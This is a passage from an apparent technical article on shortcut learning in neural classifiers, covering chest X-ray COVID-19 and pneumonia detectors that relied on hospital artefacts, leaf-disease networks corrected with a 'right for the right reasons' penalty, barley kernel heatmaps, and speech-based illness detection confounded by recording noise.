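Shaya also found an artefact that masking the ground would not necessarily remove. He trained networks on images of 30 types of vehicle from both 15° and 60°, and of 10 types from only 15°, with the same number of images for each type. He did this four times so that each of the 40 types was among the 10 once. The networks correctly identified 9.0% of the 60° images of those 10 types, compared with 22.4% for networks trained without any 60° images.

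The extra images had made the networks worse at recognising the vehicles that lacked them. In training, every image from 60° showed one of the 30 types. The networks seem to have learned that a steep view means one of those 30, because they labelled 89.5% of the images of the types missing from the 60° training data as one of them. They identified the 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time at 60°, so a developer who tested only the vehicles with complete training images would not have noticed the problem.

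## COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers training networks on chest X-rays had few images of patients with the disease. They collected these from journal articles and websites, and took X-rays of people without COVID-19 from older public collections, some of them hundreds of times larger. Because the two labels came from different sources, anything that distinguished the sources, such as lettering or sharpness, also predicted the label. In many of the combined datasets, the source predicted the label almost perfectly, whereas the ground in MSTAR only helps to identify the vehicle.

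*Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) describes DarkCovidNet, one of the most cited networks, which used 127 COVID-19 images and reportedly detected 95% of cases. One group of radiologists detected 64% from X-rays alone. The paper also describes research that compared COVID-19 patients of all ages with pneumonia patients who were all children, so a network could do well by telling adults from children. A review it cites found that 29 of 37 papers had not tested their networks on data from elsewhere.

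### Pneumonia and the hospital

A warning came two years before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from Indiana, which supplied no training images, for an external test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

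A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images. AUC, also called AUROC, is based on pairs of one positive and one negative image. The network reached 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained on images from just one of the hospitals. It reached 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The combined figure is higher than both of its parts because most pairs in the combined test compare patients from different hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right and about half of the others. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule, which uses only the hospital, would reach an AUC of 0.861.

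A network could learn this rule. One trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to show left and right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the tokens would therefore not have hidden the source.

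To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech's group drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
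| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals used in training. The decline in Indiana is less certain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide. Still, only the balanced set showed no significant gap between the training hospitals and Indiana.

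### Two COVID-19 collections

The COVID-19 collections resembled the extreme rows of this table. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a widely used type of network in the same way as the published detectors, rather than testing those detectors themselves. Their Dataset I combined 408 X-rays (262 patients) that other researchers had collected from publications and websites as examples of COVID-19 with 112,120 NIH X-rays (30,805 patients) without it. Dataset II was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 1,596 images (1,015 patients) with COVID-19, from several hospitals, and 96,270 images (63,939 patients) without it, from a single hospital and an earlier period.

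They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on held-back images from that dataset and 0.70 on the second. Networks trained on the second had an AUC of 0.992 on its held-back images and 0.76 on the first. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset. Drawing both labels from one region did not prevent the problem.

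DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might have been less able to learn artefacts, did no better on the outside data. The labels might also have meant different things in the two datasets, because X-rays chosen for publication tend to show visible disease, whereas the positive labels in Valencia came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

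### What the attributions marked

The heatmaps came from expected gradients, a method that runs integrated gradients from many baselines and averages the results. Instead of a black image, DeGrave's group used X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data as baselines. A missing feature can then receive a nonzero attribution. For the untagged horse with a score of 1 × shape + 3 × tag, if half of the baseline images have a tag, the tag's attribution is −3 with those baselines and 0 with the others, for an average of −1.5. With only a baseline without a tag, it was zero.

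Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the markers for left and right, which looked different in the positive and negative sources, or arrows that appeared only in the images from publications. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart or the diaphragm. The heatmap for one COVID-19 patient's X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm.

By themselves, these heatmaps would not prove much about the markers, which are conspicuous in the same way as the watermarks in Clark's experiments.

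### Generated counterfactual images

DeGrave's group also altered chest X-rays with a CycleGAN, which trains two image-altering networks together. One network, G, makes X-rays without COVID-19 look positive, and the other, F, makes positive X-rays look negative. Two further networks are trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones, while G and F are trained to produce images that these networks classify as real.

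With only this training, G could ignore the patient and return any convincing COVID-19 X-ray. A second objective prevents that by keeping the following sum small:

‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Each term sums the pixel differences between an original image and the version that has gone through both networks. F can restore x only if G has kept most of the details specific to x, so G tends to change the features that distinguish the two groups and leave the rest of the image alone.

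The altered images showed both kinds of feature. G made the lungs whiter, as COVID-19 does, and F made them darker. But the program also often added or removed markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness at the borders of the image. The method revealed the border changes without anyone having to suspect the borders first. A heatmap can highlight a border without showing what about it matters, whereas the altered image shows that the border has become lighter or darker.

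The classifier took no part in training the CycleGAN, so these pictures show how the two sources differ, not which of the differences a particular classifier relies on. DeGrave and colleagues gave the altered images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. They conclude that the program had altered most of the features the classifiers used, but a classifier that relied only on the markers would also have changed its answer, and so might one that reacted to faint traces left by the program. It's safer to conclude that the changes together were enough to change the answer. A counterfactual program that uses the classifier's output while altering the image would narrow this down, but if it made several changes at once, someone would still have to separate them.

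### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

To separate the features' effects, DeGrave's group edited one feature at a time. They swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, and recorded the classifiers' output in log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

For the patient without COVID-19, the marker from the other source raised the output from −13.86 to −0.01, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. For the patient with COVID-19, the output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. None of the random patches lowered the output for the positive image as much, and only four of the 1,000 raised the output for the negative image more. The classifier therefore relied on the markers, but other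 features of the positive image were enough to keep its classification positive. Those features could have been signs of the disease or other artefacts.

The position of the shoulders was a less obvious possible shortcut. They tended to be at the very top of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 into the top corners, the output rose from −11.24 to −4.77, again a larger increase than nearly all random patches produced. The predicted probability was still below 1%, so the change would not have caused a false alarm in this patient, but it could in a patient whose score was already close to the threshold.

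These edits are the strongest part of the study because they meet the definition of reliance and include a control for the damage that editing does.

### External tests that share the artefact

The external AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may still be too high. Testing on external data reveals reliance on an artefact only if the artefact is related to the label differently in that data. The shoulders were higher in the COVID-19 images of both datasets, so a network that had learned to use shoulder position in one dataset would also benefit from it in the other. Both external tests also shared a basic flaw with the training data, because each took its positive and negative images from different sources.

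DeGrave and colleagues suggest that a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays could help in the same way. Networks trained to recognise either of these did so with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher, even on outside images. This shows that a COVID-19 detector could pick them up, but not that they raised its external score. The direction of the X-rays seems likely to have lowered it. In Valencia, 58% of the images from the COVID-19 source were taken from the front, compared with 5% of the others. In Dataset I, the shares were 26% and 40%, so a network that learned this association from one dataset would be misled by it in the other.

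They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The edits and the shared artefacts make that plausible, but the AUCs don't measure how much of the performance came from those signs. Performance may have dropped partly because the networks had learned real signs of COVID-19 but couldn't recognise them in images from unfamiliar machines.

A better external test takes images with and without COVID-19 from the same place and time. Haynes and colleagues had such a test set, with 426 COVID-19 images and 426 others that a hospital in Granada collected over the same period. They trained six networks on a typical small collection of 184 COVID-19 images and 5,000 others, part of which they kept for testing. The class weights they report are consistent with a training set of only 78 COVID-19 images. On the Granada images, DarkCovidNet's AUC fell from a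 perfect 1.000 to 0.510, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Hiding the lungs

Haynes and colleagues also placed a black box over the lungs in the test images, which hides nearly everything a radiologist would use to recognise COVID-19. For comparison, they placed a box at random in another copy of each image. These are the AUCs:

| Network | Whole image | Random box | Lungs hidden | Granada |
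|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.510 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.609 |
| DenseNet, first trained on photographs | 0.946 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.571 |
| Small network | 0.840 | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.505 |
| DenseNet, first trained on other chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.453 | 0.743 |
| DenseNet, first trained on X-rays including over 3,000 with COVID-19 | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.772 |

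For the small network and the DenseNet pretrained on photographs, hiding the lungs had almost the same effect as hiding a random area. Deep-COVID still had an AUC of 0.910 with the lungs hidden. The unfamiliar black area would have lowered the scores, so it can't explain why they stayed high. However, if the size or position of the box covering the lungs followed their outline, it may still have indicated how the patient was positioned, which differed between the sources in DeGrave's data.

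A large drop in performance when the lungs are hidden is harder to interpret. DarkCovidNet's performance dropped more than Deep-COVID's, but it could not detect COVID-19 at all on images from Granada, even with the lungs visible. It had probably used something in the lung area other than the disease. An image's source can also affect how the lungs look, by changing the sharpness or brightness of the whole image. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports a test in which everything except the lungs was blacked out. The networks performed as well as before and were still biased towards the source. The researchers traced this bias to overall pixel values, not to text or symbols. When they used masked images from a single realistic source, the networks detected fewer than 70% of the COVID-19 cases, not far from the 64% reported for radiologists.

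Haynes and colleagues recommend training on related X-rays first. The networks in the last two rows of the table did best in Granada, which gives this recommendation some support. But one of them had an AUC of only 0.629 on whole images and 0.597 with the random box, so its 0.453 with the lungs hidden is weak evidence of what it relied on. The other had already been trained on far more COVID-19 images than the rest. Earlier training on photographs may have helped with the horses, but it did not have the same benefit here, and DeGrave's main network had that training too.

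### Audits of later networks

Networks trained to detect other diseases can also rely on artefacts. In *Mask of truth* (2024), networks trained on whole chest X-rays did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, for every class tested. Part of the difference may be due to how much of the image each mask removes. On photographs of the eye, the same procedure gave results closer to those expected of networks that rely on the relevant region, so the severity of the problem varies between types of medical image.

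Researchers can also check a collection for artefacts before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks, called detectives, that each respond to only one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness. If a detective can tell the positive images from the negative ones, the collection contains that artefact. COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, had artefacts of sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. Those three could still contain other kinds of artefact for which nobody had trained a detective.

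Foundation models are attractive when there are few positive images, because most of the learning has already taken place. But if the foundation model treats two X-rays as similar because of an artefact, every classifier built on it can inherit the problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) had very few COVID-19 cases, so it trained a small classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The classifier reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes, but its predictions were uneven and not robust. To check whether the foundation model relied on artefacts, the paper used a form of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar and needs no labels.

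More recent papers still treat the problem as unsolved, although they add less direct evidence. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from March 2025, offers software for finding such faults in a collection and notes that more data don't necessarily help. Delzer and Bender wrote in 2026 that Clever Hans predictors are common in medical tasks, but the cases they cite are older and include the pneumonia study by Zech's group. Direct tests of foundation models adapted to small medical collections seem rare, so it is hard to say whether these models rely on artefacts less often than earlier networks did.

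### When context is evidence

One objection to these audits is that doctors also use context, and a feature outside the lungs may be a real sign of illness that a network should not have to ignore. DeGrave and colleagues count the diaphragm and the outline of the heart as likely artefacts because radiologists don't routinely use them to assess COVID-19. But a patient who is short of breath may be unable to breathe in deeply, which changes the position of the diaphragm. A standard based on current practice would rule out any sign that radiologists have not yet learned to use.

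Accuracy on held-back images from the same collection can't settle such disputes. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), masking everything except a tight area around the lungs reduced one network's average AUC from 0.783 to 0.777 and another's from 0.794 to 0.786. The paper suggests that the mask removed useful diagnostic context, but it may equally have removed artefacts that also helped the networks classify those test images. The drops are also about as small as the variation between repetitions.

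Another option is to have radiologists mark the disease and treat the surrounding region as legitimate for a network to use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines a slightly enlarged region around the lungs and heart and checks it against radiologists' annotations in three collections. On average, 96% to 99% of the annotated area lies inside this region. This standard would reveal a network that relies on a corner marker, but not one that relies on brightness or on an artefact within the chest.

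Zech and colleagues give an example of a shortcut that works across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that relies on the tube could do well at hospitals everywhere, because they all use this treatment. In an emergency department, it would miss the patients who need it most, because they haven't been given a tube yet. External tests on archived X-rays might not reveal this problem.

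The department where a patient was X-rayed is a more difficult case, because it is related to the patient's risk. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network could tell the two groups apart in all 6,254 test images, partly because the machines came from different manufacturers. But the doctor already knows where the patient is, and might count the same evidence twice. The odds of pneumonia are about 0.70 on the wards and 0.49 in the emergency department, a ratio of 1.43. If a doctor starts from the ward's 41% and then accepts a score that the network has raised by the same ratio because the patient is on a ward, the estimate rises to 50% without any new information about the lungs.

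The clinicians who will act on the network's output have to decide what counts as an artefact, and to do so they need to know when the network will be used and what they will already know by then. An explanation can show that the network relies on a chest tube. The tube is an artefact if the network is supposed to find untreated patients, but it is the intended feature if the network checks whether a tube is in the right place.

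## Crop images, and experts who correct a network's explanations

An expert who recognises an artefact in a heatmap can try to correct the network instead of discarding it. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tried this with networks that detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. The networks relied largely on the gel under the leaves. A plant physiologist rejected the gel as a basis for detecting the disease, and the researchers retrained the networks with a penalty for using it.

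### Leaf discs on agar

The researchers sprayed fungal spores on greenhouse plants and kept the plants in plastic bags for 48 hours. After 9, 14 or 19 days, they punched 2 cm wide discs from the leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient gel. Discs from untreated plants served as healthy controls. A hyperspectral camera, which measures many narrow bands of light, then recorded each disc daily for five days. The bands covered 380 to 1010 nanometres, which includes some infrared. The researchers also made ordinary colour images by keeping only the red, green and blue bands.

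The dataset has 2,410 images, 504 of healthy discs and 1,906 of inoculated ones. The paper reports numbers of discs and images but not plants, and its figures are inconsistent. It describes 18 control discs and 30 discs for each of the three stages, which would give only 540 images over five days. If each disc appears at most five times, 2,410 images require at least 482 discs. Either way, there are far fewer independent examples than images. The researchers kept all images of a disc in either the training or the test data, so a network could not score well by recognising individual discs. Discs from the same plant could still have been in both sets.

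### Gel instead of leaf

The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes. A network that labelled every image "diseased" would be right for 79% of the images but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The network for colour images, which was pretrained on ImageNet, reached 89%, and the network for hyperspectral images reached 99%. The 99% figure looked suspicious because only about half of the inoculated discs had visible spots.

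Schramowski and colleagues computed Grad-CAM heatmaps and grouped them with a version of spectral relevance analysis. The hyperspectral network's heatmaps fell into two groups. Those for healthy discs covered large areas of the leaf, while those for inoculated discs marked the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The colour network also used the background, though less exclusively.

The researchers then measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and inoculated discs. Infected leaves may have released something into the agar, or the plates may have differed from the start. Either way, the agar is an artefact, because sugar beet in a field doesn't grow on it.

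### The correction loop

The method is called explanatory interactive learning, and it works like this:

1. Train the network on the labelled images available.
2. Pick an unlabelled image that is likely to be informative, and compute the network's answer and a heatmap.
3. Show them to an expert. If the answer is wrong, the expert gives the right label. If the answer is right but the heatmap marks something irrelevant, the expert marks that region.
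4. Add the correction to the training data, train again and return to step 2, until the network is good enough or the expert has no more time.

The case that matters for artefacts is when the network gives the right answer but its explanation is wrong. Correcting labels can't help, because the label is already right.

Training can use the marked region in two ways. One method adds counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but different values in the marked region. The other penalises the network for being sensitive to that region. On pictures of clothing with a planted artefact, both methods raised test accuracy from 48% to between 82% and 85%. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports improvements for every method of this kind that it tested.

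For the sugar beet, the researchers simulated the loop. The physiologist looked at the first networks' answers and heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers then masked everything except the leaf in every image and retrained the networks from their original starting values. The experiment shows what one general decision by an expert can achieve, but not how much work it would take to correct each image separately in a real loop.

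### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The loss is the number that training makes as small as possible. Theirs has three terms:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [ Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards correct answers. Here yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to that class. The second term penalises the network for being sensitive to pixels that the expert has marked as irrelevant. The derivative measures how sensitive the network's log-probabilities are to xₙⱼ, the value of pixel j in image n, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked that pixel and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the network's parameters θᵢ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms.

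Suppose an image has just two pixels, one on the leaf and one on the agar, and each is 1 if its colour suggests disease and 0 if not. A simple network computes a weighted sum s of the two and gives "diseased" a probability p of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The expert has marked the agar pixel. With two classes, the derivative for a pixel is its weight times (1 − 2p). The table compares three such networks on a diseased disc where both pixels are 1, leaving out λ₁ and the third term:

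| Score s | Probability of disease | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × leaf + 3 × agar | 0.982 | 0.018 | 8.36 |
| 3 × leaf + 1 × agar | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.93 |
| 4 × leaf | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 |

All three networks give the same answer with the same confidence, so the first term is the same for each. The second term is (3 × −0.964)² = 8.36 for the network that relies mainly on the agar, and 0 for the one that ignores it. The leaf pixel adds nothing to this penalty, however large its weight, so training with this loss shifts weight from the agar to the leaf even though the answer was already right.

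The penalty also works on images without the artefact. If the agar pixel is 0, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives it no attribution, but the first network is still sensitive to the pixel and gets a penalty of 1.92.

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on images of handwritten digits, each with a grey patch added in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level that this type of network reached on digits without patches.

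With few training examples, the penalty helped in one case and hurt in another. In a toy task with 5 × 5 images, a network could get the right answer from either the corner pixels or the middle of the top row. Without the penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised reliance on everything except the corners, a network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. But when they penalised reliance on only the corners, the network was less accurate than an ordinary one until it had enough examples to learn the top-row rule. Blocking an artefact can therefore make a network less accurate when data are scarce, if the intended feature is harder to learn.

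Marking images also takes time. Getting the network to switch rules took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every batch of training images included some of them.

Ross's group also offer a method for when nobody knows which region to mark. A program marks the pixels the first network is most sensitive to, trains a second network with a penalty on those pixels, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits, the artefact no longer affected the second network.

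### The networks before and after correction

Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM gets its information, instead of to the pixels. They then tested the hyperspectral network on the original test images and on copies with a uniform background. One background was the average colour of everything outside the leaves, and the other was the average colour of whole images. These are the balanced accuracies:

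| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

After correction, the heatmaps highlighted only the leaf. On inoculated discs, they often highlighted specific spots that the first network had made little use of. These heatmaps are weak evidence that the correction worked, because the training penalised the same gradients that Grad-CAM uses, and the researchers chose λ₁ by looking at the heatmaps.

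The changed backgrounds are a better test. The original network's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The corrected network did much better, but it still lost 8 and 13 points when only the background changed. A network that ignored the background would have lost nothing. The correction therefore reduced the network's reliance on the background without removing it, even though the heatmaps no longer showed it.

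The colour network was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but it kept using the background in some runs, even when the researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range. The colour images don't contain these wavelengths, and the penalty can't supply information about the disease that the images lack.

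They also corrected a network trained on 1,470 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, including horses with the source tag. Its heatmaps marked the tag before correction but not afterwards, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Both this network and the one that ignored the tag in Lapuschkin's study had already trained on ImageNet. If the heatmaps are right, earlier training on photographs does not reliably prevent a network from relying on the tag.

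### Why accuracy can fall when a network improves

Accuracy fell on the original sugar-beet images and the PASCAL photographs because the test images still contained the artefacts, as happened with the radar networks after Li's group equalised the brightness of the ground. Suppose the agar alone gives the right answer for 99% of test images and the leaf alone for 90%. A network that switches from the agar to the leaf loses 9 points on this test. On leaves without agar, the old network would have to guess, while the new one could still be right about 90% of the time.

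For the same reason, Ross and colleagues advise against choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy when the validation images share the artefact. They recommend a value that makes the first two terms of the loss roughly equal. If λ₁ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing, so a fall in accuracy can also mean that the penalty is too strong. Testing on images where the artefact is missing or altered can show which explanation is right.

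The corrected network's 95% may be too high. A network that recognised every healthy disc, but only those inoculated discs with visible spots, would have a balanced accuracy of about 75%. The leaves may reflect light differently before spots appear, which would make the hyperspectral network useful for early detection. But the paper describes the control plants as untreated, while the inoculated plants had been sprayed and bagged. If spraying or bagging changed the leaves, the network could have learned to recognise those changes, and masking the background would not have prevented this.

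### Trust in the explanations

Schramowski's group also ran an online study of trust with 106 people. Participants learned that a 3 × 3 image is positive if its two top corners are white. They then saw a simulated AI system classify 30 images, and its accuracy rose to 100% over three blocks of ten. One group saw no explanations. The other two saw red dots on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most. The dots came to match the correct rule for one group and a wrong rule for the other.

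As accuracy rose, people in the first two groups became more confident that the system had learned the right rule. Those who saw the wrong rule did not, although the answers were the same. They also trusted the system less overall than the other groups did. Correct explanations did not significantly increase overall trust compared with no explanations.

People think less of a system that gives right answers but wrong explanations, at least when they know the rule and the explanation is two dots. The participants didn't correct any explanations, so the study can't show whether correcting a network increases trust in it. The evidence on that is mixed. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found a negative bias among people who gave more interactive feedback on object detection, where each error has one right correction.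 It cites studies of more subjective tasks in which such feedback increased trust.

The quality of people's corrections matters more for the network. Pesenti and Tentori (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people on tasks that imitate the correction loop. The feedback was generally satisfactory, and the order of correct and wrong explanations had only a small, inconsistent effect on it.

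### Where the penalty cannot reach

The loss penalises what the explanation shows, so it corrects the network only as far as the explanation is faithful. The explanation here is a gradient, which can be zero for an input that matters, as in Sundararajan's example of a score that rises and then stays flat. A network can therefore rely on a marked pixel without being penalised.

Moving the penalty to the last convolutional layer creates another problem, because each position in that layer combines information from a wide area of the image. A position over the leaf can therefore also carry information about the agar around it, which may be why the corrected network still reacted to the background. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes both the explanations and the user's feedback are faithful.

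The expert must also be able to mark the artefact as a region of the image. *Classification of wheat diseases using deep learning networks* recommends photographing every disease category in the same range of weather, so that a network cannot use the weather to tell them apart. Weather changes the light, which affects every pixel, as a sepia tone does. An expert therefore could not mark its effect without marking the disease too.

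### Barley kernels and the right region to mark

Even a visible defect can be hard to mark. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, a collaboration between the Technical University of Denmark and FOSS, which makes grain-testing equipment. They trained one network to recognise pink fusarium, a fungal infection that can leave toxins in the grain, and another to recognise skinned barley kernels, which have lost part of their husk. The first network trained on 18,828 images and the second on 10,308, and both were about 96% accurate on test images from the same database.

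A kernel with pink fusarium is often pinkish all over, so the right region to mark might be the whole kernel. For a skinned kernel, it could be the bare patch or the edge of the remaining husk. An expert may also need to see healthy parts for comparison. One annotator marked regions on 173 kernels for pink fusarium and 145 for skinning, choosing only kernels where the region seemed obvious.

The researchers compared these marks with heatmaps from 13 explanation methods and an average of them. Heatmaps from one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation agreed best with the marks. That variant also ranked first for both defects when the researchers combined all their quality measures, but another variant of the same method ranked second to last for skinned kernels. An expert in a correction loop might therefore see a problem in one heatmap and none in another, although both explain the same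 answer by the same network.

The paper calls the agreement with the marks surprisingly good, given how hard it is to define the right region. A news article from DTU Compute, the university department where Tětková works, puts more emphasis on the problems, reporting that heatmaps often highlighted a mix of correct and incorrect areas and that models often focused on shadows or background variations. The researchers had masked the background in every image, so these networks can't have used background differences as a spurious cue, although they could have used the outline of the kernel as one. A heatmap that marks the masked area may just be a poor explanation.

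The team also checked the annotator's marks without heatmaps. They replaced the marked pixels first and scored how quickly the network's probability for the right class fell, with a higher score for a faster fall. The score was 0.50 for skinned kernels and 0.18 for pink fusarium, so the fusarium network depended much less on what the annotator had marked. Tětková and colleagues suggest that infected kernels may have other diseases too and look generally unhealthy. The network may also have found the pink colour elsewhere on the kernel. An expert who penalised everything outside the marks could have stopped the network from using real signs of the infection as well as any artefacts.

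## Speech recordings used to detect illness

Researchers are training neural networks to detect illness from the voice, because Parkinson's disease, for example, can make speech quiet, breathy and monotonous, and people with Alzheimer's disease often struggle to find words. But recordings also contain background sound from the room and the microphone. Most listeners ignore this sound, whereas the agar under the sugar-beet leaves was easy to see once a heatmap highlighted it. If the background sound in patients' recordings differs from that in healthy speakers' recordings, a network may learn to recognise that difference.

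### Small collections from different rooms

Developers of speech recognition can train on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. Berisha and Liss (2024) report in *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* that the largest samples in the clinical research reviews they cite contain only tens to hundreds of minutes. Each recording needs a patient, a record of symptoms and a diagnosis, and the diagnosis may be wrong. Estimated misdiagnosis rates are 25% to 50% for early Parkinson's disease and 40% for Alzheimer's. In the review *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, 25 of the 54 studies had fewer than 30 people per group.

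Patients already come to a clinic, so it is convenient to record them there. Healthy volunteers may be recorded in a university laboratory instead, perhaps months later and with a newer microphone. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls such differences in medical datasets "a rather common scenario".

In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) compared the ratio of speech to noise in recordings of healthy speakers and patients with dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. In UA-Speech, the ratio averaged 3.7 decibels for healthy speakers and −7.6 for patients, so the noise was about 13 times as powerful, relative to the speech, in the patients' recordings. Some of this difference may be a symptom, because a patient who speaks softly has a lower ratio even in the same room.

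### Dementia detection from silence

The best-known case is the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, in which people describe a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, adapted wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned from a large amount of unlabelled speech, to different parts of these recordings. They did the same with a Mandarin collection. These are the accuracies:

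| Part of the recording | Pitt, original | Pitt, noise removed and volume equalised | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

Patients could be identified almost perfectly from the silence in the Pitt recordings. Cleaning the recordings removed most of this information and lowered the accuracy for whole recordings to about the same level as for Mandarin. The same cleaning hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably did little damage to the speech itself.

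Another of their tests is better evidence of what a network had learned. They trained a network on the participants' speech alone, then tested it on the interviewer's voice, counting the participant's diagnosis as the right answer. The Pitt network was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin collection. Interviewers may talk differently to people with dementia, which could partly explain both figures. But the Pitt network was trained only on participants' speech and could still usually identify the participant's group from the interviewer's voice, so it had very likely learned something about the recording conditions.

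### The 2026 audit

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other collections. They trained separate classifiers on the first second of each recording, on the stretches without speech, and on the full recording. The classifiers were sets of decision trees that used either standard sound measurements or the output of wav2vec 2.0. About 80% of the speakers were for training and the rest for testing. The scores in this table come from the wav2vec version:

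| Collection | Task | Speakers | First seconds without speech | Score, first second | Score, silence | Score, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 84% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 15 | 85% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's | 37 | 61–65% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's | 112 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 26% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

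When the first second of a recording contained a voice, it was often the interviewer's in DAIC-WOZ, and in MDVR-KCL it was always the experimenter speaking faintly.

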